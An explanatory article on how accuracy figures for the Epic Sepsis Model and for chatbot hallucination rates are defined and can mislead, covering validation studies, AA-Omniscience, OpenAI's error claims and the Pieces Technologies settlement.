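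Epic Systems, an American patient-records software company, makes perhaps the most widely used sepsis alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model. It released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. In August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

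Every 15 minutes, the model gives a patient a score from 0 to 100 based on information already in their record, such as age, temperature, laboratory results and medicines. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and doctors or nurses get an alert when a patient's score reaches it. Epic recommended thresholds around 6 for version 1 and suggests 25 as a starting point for version 2.

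### Version 1 in Michigan and Houston

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1, based on tests at three sites. The AUROC measures only how well the scores rank patients, but a hospital manager could easily have taken it to mean that the alarm was right about 80% of the time.

The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis.

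In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the same version at the same threshold on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. They calculated its accuracy twice, first counting only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, then counting sepsis at any time during the visit or any hospital stay that followed.

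| | Michigan, whole stay | Houston, within 6 hours | Houston, whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases counted | 2,552 | 3,730 | 5,433 |
| Patients flagged | 6,971 | 7,183 | 7,183 |
| Flagged patients counted as sepsis | 843 | 550 | 2,253 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| Specificity | 83% | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| PPV | 12% | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The two Houston columns describe the same alerts but differ in how they classify 1,703 flagged patients who had sepsis, though not in the six hours after the alert. These patients are false alarms in the first column and successes in the second. Neither is quite right for an early warning. In about half of the 2,253 cases, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes.

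The Houston specificity of 95.3% is high mainly because the alarm went off during only 4.9% of visits, and the NPV of 97.7% is high mainly because sepsis is rare. Ostermayer and colleagues simulated an alarm that went off at random, and it had a specificity of 95.5% and an NPV of 98%.

### Why Epic and Michigan got different figures

Epic trained version 1 on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practices vary, and that a model built this way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Singh did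 not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

A later Michigan study, reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how much the timing matters. The researchers used the scores the model had already given to about 77,000 patients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, to calculate the AUROC for different parts of the stay.

| Scores included | AUROC |
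|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order a blood culture, a laboratory test for infection in the blood, when they suspect sepsis. Before the order, the model ranked patients hardly better than chance. The researchers suspect that it relied partly on signs of the doctors' suspicion, such as tests and treatments in the record. The 0.87 correctly measures how well the scores separate the two groups over a whole stay, but it includes scores that came too late to help anyone.

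Measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Cull and colleagues tested version 1 in 2023 using diagnosis codes to identify sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. An outside team could therefore reproduce the company's figure with a similar definition, which suggests that much of the gap between Epic's results and its critics' came from the reference standard. It does not show that the definition is a good one.

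Epic also said that Michigan's threshold was too low for ordinary use. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports the company's statement that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on a ward need a higher one. This is a fair point about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have caught even fewer sepsis cases than the 33% caught at Michigan's, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which covers every threshold.

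The company added that the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom staff might otherwise have missed. The alarm flagged 6,971 patients in all, so staff would have had to check about 38 for each of the 183. Jercich's article describes the 183 as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, but they are 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, so the alarm must have caught a higher share of the missed patients.

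### More alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan turned off the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

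| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The model had not changed, but hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many healthier patients were missing and those who remained were sicker on average. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, including those with COVID-19. More than a quarter of patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

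A model can produce more alerts without having got worse, because each alert is more likely to be correct when sepsis is more common. With Michigan's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, the model would flag 178 of 1,000 patients at a base rate of 5%, and about 17 of them would have sepsis. At a base rate of 15%, it would flag 194, and about 50 would have sepsis. The PPV would rise from 9% to 26%.

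A higher base rate cannot explain the whole increase, since in this example it adds only 16 alerts per 1,000 patients. The sicker mix of patients probably changed the error rates too. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows whether the extra alerts were mostly right. A hospital would have to check the records of a sample of flagged patients to find out. Turning the alarm off may have been sensible even if the alerts were correct, because nurses had little time and most hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, not a virus.

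### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 uses a different statistical method, and a hospital can tune it by training it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had already tuned the model. The researchers then calculated the threshold that would have given 60% sensitivity at each site.

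| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Base rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
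| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

(The last row is a calculation from the figures above it.)

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but only the third-highest PPV. Oregon had the highest PPV although its AUROC was the second lowest. Sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon as at MetroHealth, which raised Oregon's PPV. If MetroHealth's patients had sepsis as often as Oregon's, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 51%. At MetroHealth's base rate, Oregon's PPV would be about 8%. A hospital choosing between products by AUROC would learn little about how many false alarms its staff would get.

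The thresholds also differ widely. A threshold of 14 in Michigan gives the same sensitivity as one of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. The sensitivity is the same everywhere only because the researchers chose each threshold to make it so. They chose the thresholds using the same patients on whom they then measured the PPV, and a hospital may use a different threshold.

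Epic advises against relying on a score from a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count (a routine test) is not yet available. Wong and colleagues therefore ignored those scores and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Leaving them out may be reasonable when judging how well the model predicts, since it had no usable score for them. But a nurse who hears that the alarm catches 60% of sepsis cases would assume they were included. If they count as missed, as in the STARD example of inconclusive results, the alarm caught 42% of sepsis cases in Michigan.

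Cases of sepsis that nobody recognised are also missing from all four columns. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it counts these patients as not having it. Any sensitivity figure calculated this way excludes the cases where an alarm would be most valuable.

Version 2 still did better at every site and every threshold than version 1, which the researchers ran in the background on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity from 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, version 2's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests of version 2, so this time most of the independent results were as good as the company's or better.

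### Why hospitals get different results

Michigan and Oregon, the sites with only a large specialist hospital, had lower AUROCs than the other two. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital than sepsis that begins there, which tends to be more complicated. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% in Michigan.

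The same thing happened with version 1. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 visits and stays at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Very sick patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it, which makes the two groups harder for the model to separate. This is the spectrum effect again, so the model tends to rank patients least accurately at the hospitals with the most sepsis.

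Accuracy can vary as much within one health system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a tuned version 2 of the model on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

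Their main purpose was to compare three definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which Epic also used to train version 2. Official reports on hospital quality use SEP-1, and the Adult Sepsis Event is designed for public health statistics. The model and its scores were the same in every column.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
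| Base rate | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV with a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

The number of patients with sepsis varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the definition. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3 because fewer patients qualify. Epic said in Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that sepsis has no universally accepted definition and that it chose Sepsis-3 for version 2 on doctors' advice. No biopsy or similar test would settle which definition is right, so an accuracy statement for a sepsis alarm has to name the one it uses.

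Epic reported a PPV of 14% to 20% for version 2 at a sensitivity of 60%, and Dutta and colleagues found 20%. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. The model did not get noticeably worse when they excluded scores from after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it did when they excluded scores from after the first order for a lactate test, another common response to suspected sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, that exclusion lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

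### Counting stays and counting predictions

A patient who spends four days in hospital gets almost 400 scores, but most studies count each stay once, as flagged or not flagged. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this method with counting predictions throughout the stay. They used 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The model was an untuned version 2 with an alert threshold of 25, and staff never saw its alerts.

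| | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| Per prediction, with alerts muted for eight hours after each one | 0.53 | | |

To measure accuracy per stay, the researchers gave each patient a single score. For a patient who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for anyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. In several ways, this makes the model look better than it would to a nurse.

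- The researchers knew when sepsis had begun, so they could look for a high score in exactly the right eight hours. Nobody on the ward knows when those hours have started.
- False alerts disappear if the patient later develops sepsis. An alert on Monday followed by sepsis on Friday doesn't count as a mistake, because only the last eight hours matter.
- Repeated false alerts on the same patient count as one.
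- Patients without sepsis went home sooner. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so most of them had little time to set off a false alert.

One feature has the opposite effect, because a patient without sepsis who stays for two weeks has all that time to trigger a false alert. But such long stays were uncommon.

Suppose one patient has one alert each on Monday, Tuesday and Friday, and develops sepsis five hours after the Friday alert. A second patient has three alerts and never develops sepsis. Counted per hospital stay, the PPV is 50%, because one of the two flagged patients developed sepsis. But a nurse who answered all six alerts would have found only one that came within eight hours before sepsis, a PPV of 17%.

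For the second method, Tuttle and colleagues checked each patient every hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. Then they averaged the results across hours, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

This is closer to what staff experience, but it also has limits. The results depend on the chosen time windows, so an alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false although it might have been useful. A score that stays high all night counts as a false alert at every hourly check, which may be more alerts than staff would see. The average also hides changes during the stay. The PPV fell steeply soon after admission, and 72.4% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours, so an alert in the first few hours deserves more attention than the 4% average would warrant.

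Other teams got much better results per prediction. The AUROC was 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, also for predictions eight hours ahead, and between 0.75 and 0.85 at the four health systems for predictions 12 hours ahead. Those models were tuned, unlike the Tufts model, but that probably isn't the whole reason for the gap, since the AUROCs per stay at Tufts and Mass General Brigham were almost the same (0.86 and 0.89). The hour-by-hour averaging may also have lowered the Tufts figure, because it compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, so the model gets no credit for correctly giving new arrivals higher risk scores.

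The PPVs agree much more closely. At the four health systems, between 3% and 5% of predictions above the threshold were followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and Tufts found 4% within 8 hours. Low PPVs per prediction therefore do not depend on one team's method or on whether a hospital has tuned the model.

Many hospitals mute the alarm for a patient after an alert, to avoid interrupting staff repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, hide the alerts that would have come just before sepsis begins. Part of the fall may come from the measure itself, because muting removes the patients with the highest scores from the comparison. Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour mute at the four health systems. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the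 remaining ones were false.

### Specificity in older and younger patients

At Tufts, the error rates per stay differed greatly by age.

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| PPV | 22.9% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The overall specificity of 87.6% doesn't describe the youngest or the oldest patients. Among patients without sepsis, about one in three of those over 69 set off the alarm, compared with fewer than one in 100 of those under 34. Patients over 69 accounted for about a quarter of the stays but about 60% of the false alarms.

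The oldest group has the highest base rate, which normally raises PPV, but its PPV is the lowest because so many older patients without sepsis scored above 25. In young patients, the alarm caught only 19 of 54 sepsis cases, although with so few cases the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%. Lowering the threshold for younger patients and raising it for older ones would make the error rates more alike, but the higher threshold would miss more sepsis among older patients, who have most of the cases.

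Differences by sex were small. Specificity was 84.7% for white patients and 94.0% for Black patients, and sensitivity was 63.1% and 59.7%, respectively. Sepsis was about twice as common among the white patients (3.9% compared with 1.9%), and the PPVs were similar at 14.3% and 16.3%.

### The pooled result and Epic's defence

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined independent tests of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The pooled AUROC for version 1 of the sepsis model was 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83.

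The pooled figure is a weak guide to any particular hospital, as Patel and colleagues themselves warn. It comes from three studies covering 11 sites, nine of them from a single study, and chance explains almost none of the variation between sites. It doesn't include Cull and colleagues' 0.83. A single hospital's figure may also change over time. At a threshold of 6, the first Michigan study found a PPV of 12% and the second found 8%. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, which was 6.6% in the first study and 4.9% in the second.

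Epic's main answer to its critics is that hospitals should adapt the model to their own patients. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic said the researchers behind the 2021 Michigan study had not calibrated the model locally, had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two published studies. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said the Northwell review mostly covered first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has built-in tuning and a published independent test. Epic recommends tuning version 2 on at least 35,000 visits or stays.

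The evidence supports much of this. Version 2 is an improvement, and the Northwell figure should not be quoted as its accuracy. But nobody has shown how much of the improvement comes from tuning. All four health systems in the largest study had tuned the model, so the study had no untuned version 2 for comparison. The untuned model at Tufts had an AUROC of 0.86 per stay, within the range of the tuned ones. The advice to tune doesn't excuse the old figures, since hospitals that bought version 1 were given a range of 0.76 to 0.83 and many would have got a lower figure.

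There is little evidence on whether the alarm saves lives, which is a separate question from its accuracy. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after their hospital introduced alerts based on version 1. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study compared one period with an earlier one and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alarm had helped nobody.

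### One sentence for the nurses

A hospital could truthfully tell its nurses that the alarm has an AUROC of 0.86, or that 98.5% of patients it does not flag never develop sepsis, but neither figure would help them much. Most nurses would read the AUROC as 86% accuracy. The 98.5% sounds reassuring, but it is only slightly higher than the 96.7% of all patients at Tufts who did not develop sepsis.

Nurses need to know what to make of an alert, and whether they can relax when there isn't one. From the Tufts figures, a hospital could write:

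> When this alarm goes off, the patient will develop sepsis in the next eight hours about 1 time in 25. About 4 in 10 patients who develop sepsis get no alert in the eight hours before it.

The first half of the sentence counts predictions because a nurse deals with one alert at a time, and the second half counts patients because a missed case harms a patient. The dates (August to October 2024) and the threshold (25) should appear beside it. The "1 in 25" figure is an average that will be too low for new arrivals.

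Some hospitals would hesitate to print "1 in 25" in case nurses started to ignore the alarm. Tuttle and colleagues think 24 false alerts for each true one would probably be unsustainable in ordinary care, but that depends on what staff must do for each alert. If a nurse only has to look at the patient and take a temperature, 25 checks to find one case of sepsis early might be worth it. If each alert leads to blood tests and antibiotics, 24 patients get treatment they may not need. Wong and colleagues suggest a quick check by the bedside nurse, or a team discussion, to sort true alerts from false ones. For a less urgent response, such as adding a patient to a watchlist for the rest of the stay, they found that staff would need to review only four to eight alerts per case.

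A hospital has to give its own numbers. If each site in the four-system study used the threshold that gives 60% sensitivity, a nurse could expect about one in four flagged patients in Oregon to develop sepsis during the stay, but about one in eight in Michigan. On a ward for older patients, the hospital should add that at Tufts about a third of patients over 69 without sepsis set off the alarm at some point.

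## Chatbots: what a "hallucination rate" counts

A hospital can test a sepsis alarm on last year's patients because next year's will be broadly similar. A chatbot has no similarly stable group of cases to test on. One user asks for the capital of France and another asks about the side effects of a rare drug, so its error rate depends on what users ask. It also depends on settings, such as whether it can search the web, and on whether it is allowed to say that it doesn't know.

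Hallucinations are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate has to choose what to divide the errors by, as the Met did with its false alerts.

### The AA-Omniscience test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely quoted hallucination rates. It comes from a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business, and the current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools, so it can't look anything up.

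Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate like this:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it measures how readily the model guesses when it doesn't know. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Both models ran at maximum effort, the setting that lets them reason longest before answering.

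Many people would take 59% to mean that most of the model's answers are false. To find the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, a reader has to multiply the rate by the number of questions the model did not get right. Take two invented models:

| | Right per 100 | Not right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 59% | 5.9 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 11% | 6.6 |

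Model A's rate is more than five times as high, but it gives fewer wrong answers.

The same arithmetic works for real models. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough figures to work out the counts for three models, and the test's own page gives enough for Claude Fable 5.2.

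| Model and effort setting | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

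(Rounding explains why one row adds up to 99.)

Fable has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but its hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy, so it must get between 65% and 79% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate is 59%, which means it gives between 12 and 21 wrong answers per 100 questions.

The last column is the most useful to someone reading an answer, because it gives the chance that a definite answer is wrong. It is close to one minus the PPV. The hallucination rate, like sensitivity, is conditional on something the user can't see, here whether the model got the question right.

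The rate is still a fair measure of guessing, and it ranks models correctly when they know the same amount. On the original test, GPT-5 at high effort and xAI's Grok 4 each got 39% of the questions right, but GPT-5's rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Based on Jackson and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and Grok 4 gave about 39.

### Models that decline to answer

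A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, just as a medical test that flags nobody has perfect specificity. Some very small models come close to this. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. On the current version, another tiny model has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

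The net score deals with this by rewarding right answers, so a model that declines everything scores zero. But it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. On that assumption Fable, with 67, is far ahead of Carbon with 54 and Argon with 46. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm, the three would be roughly level, at 43, 44 and 42. If it did more harm than that, the more cautious models would be the better choice. A person looking for quiz ideas and a pharmacist checking a dose should therefore prefer different models, just as doctors choose different thresholds for different diseases.

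The rate also depends on the effort setting. On the same questions, Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, so an accuracy statement that omits the setting could be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

News reports have left out these details. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". This matches the result at medium effort, but the 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon did not get right. Voss also lists Carbon among the models that got at least 45% right, so it gave at most 2.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the misreading made it look worse than it was. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. That is narrowly true at medium effort but false at high effort, where Argon's rate is lower.

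### When the questions change

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models' net scores fell, and Artificial Analysis says the change in questions caused this, not any change in the models. Comparing GPT-5's 81% in 2025 with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in 2026 therefore doesn't show how much OpenAI's models improved.

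The 59% also has a margin of error. The rate leaves out correct answers, so the more questions a model gets right, the fewer the rate is based on. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is based on somewhere between 630 and 1,050 of the 3,000 questions, which gives a 95% interval of about three or four points either way. The gap between Astra's 59% and Sol's 55% may be due to chance.

Even an exact figure would describe only hard questions on specialist subjects, answered without web search. It would be a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong about everyday matters or about anything it can look up.

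### Wrong claims and wrong answers

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the responses. Aigazine reports the figures from the system card, OpenAI's published document on the model's safety and performance.

| | Share of claims that were wrong | Share of answers with at least one major error |
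|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns differ so much because an answer contains several claims. If 0.8% of claims were wrong, independently of one another, an answer with seven or eight claims would contain an error about 6% of the time. A provider could truthfully advertise either figure, and most would prefer the smaller one. The share of wrong claims is also easy to reduce without making the chatbot more reliable. If one of an answer's ten claims is wrong, adding ten obviously true claims halves the error rate per claim, but the user still gets the same mistake.

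Aigazine describes the improvement as a drop of roughly 30% to 40%. By the figures in the table, GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.1 and 27% fewer than GPT-5. Its share of answers with a major error was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's and 21% lower than GPT-5's. The improvement looks larger against GPT-5.1 because that model did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

A full version of the claim would be only a little longer:

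> We tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on questions written to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 6 in 100 of its answers had at least one major factual error, compared with 9 in 100 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 7 in 100 for GPT-5 Thinking. An AI model with web access checked the answers, and it can make mistakes too.

The grader's mistakes matter more as the chatbot's error rate falls. Suppose the grader wrongly marked 5 of every 1,000 true claims as false. Then about 5 of the 8 apparent errors per 1,000 claims would be the grader's mistakes, much as PCR errors could account for the apparent false positives of lateral flow tests.

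### "68% fewer factual errors"

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in ChatGPT. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The article also says that the model makes "about 68% fewer factual errors", which is a different claim. If 10 of every 100 old answers had one error each, and 3 of every 100 new answers had three errors each, there would be 70% fewer faulty answers but only 10% fewer errors.

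A relative figure should also come with the two rates behind it. A 68% reduction could mean a drop from 10 faulty answers in 100 to about 3, or from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300. The first drop would make much more difference to how carefully users should check the answers.

The comparison also doesn't cover everyone who lost the old model. According to OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), Sol goes to people on the Plus and Pro plans. Free users moved from GPT-5.5 Instant to a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 68% figure doesn't apply to their chatbot.

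OpenAI used a third kind of count in an earlier announcement, in May 2026, that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts (Signal and Syntax, 2026). This figure can't be meaningfully multiplied with the later one for GPT-5.6 Sol to conclude that Sol makes 85% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant, because the May figure is based on claims on high-stakes prompts and the later one is based on answers.

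OpenAI also tests its models on conversations that users have flagged for factual errors. The hallucination chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers only performance on these conversations. They are good for finding weaknesses because they are hard, but the error rate on them will be much higher than in ordinary use.

Comparisons with an older model on such conversations can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. If testers give the new model only the questions that the old one got wrong, it will get 10% of them wrong and seem to have removed 90% of the errors, although it is no more accurate overall. Real models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the exaggeration is probably smaller. Testers can avoid it by using a random sample of conversations, or at least reduce it by including errors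 that users flagged in the new model's answers.

### New versions under old names

After the August update, two different models were called GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT had the new one, while Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and ChatGPT Work still had the July version. OpenAI distinguishes them by release month in its card. A customer who read about the 68% and then opened ChatGPT Work would have been using a model that the figure didn't describe.

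OpenAI publishes new documents after announced updates. It released a card for the August models, another on 7 October (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)), and a third on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)). Both October documents have a section on hallucinations in conversations that users flagged. This is much better than leaving an old figure in place, but it doesn't help with changes that a provider makes without announcing them, such as new default settings. Outsiders could detect those only by repeating a test.

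An updated model doesn't always guess less. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% at maximum effort, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had 59%. The new model could still have given fewer wrong answers. If the old model had got 65 of every 100 questions right and the new one 72, wrong answers would have fallen from 17.5 to 16.5 per 100 questions. A provider that publishes a new rate after an update therefore has to publish the new accuracy with it.

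### Pieces Technologies and "less than 1 per 100,000"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' care for hospital records. Its website advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate (Troutman Pepper (2024)). At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

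The figure "1 per 100,000" has no unit. A doctor would probably read it as a promise that fewer than one summary in 100,000 would contain a dangerous mistake, which would mean fewer than 54 severe errors in the 5.4 million summaries. If it counted single statements instead, and a summary contained 50 of them, there could have been up to 2,700 severe errors, or one for every 2,000 summaries.

The words "critical" and "severe" also need definitions, because they leave out every error that the company considered less serious. "Hallucination" needs one too. The state described it as output that is "incorrect or misleading", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, but a narrower definition could leave out omissions. A summary that fails to mention an allergy may be as dangerous as one that invents a diagnosis. Omissions can also become more common in a newer model, as when Artificial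 Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it more often left out key facts.

A rate this low is also very hard to prove. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Idemia's software, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours. If software did the checking, the result would depend on how many errors it missed.

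The Texas Attorney General alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and may have broken the state's consumer protection law. He announced the settlement on 18 September 2024 (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and complained that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement.

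The settlement requires Pieces to disclose clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean (Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*). According to Kelley Drye, the company may instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

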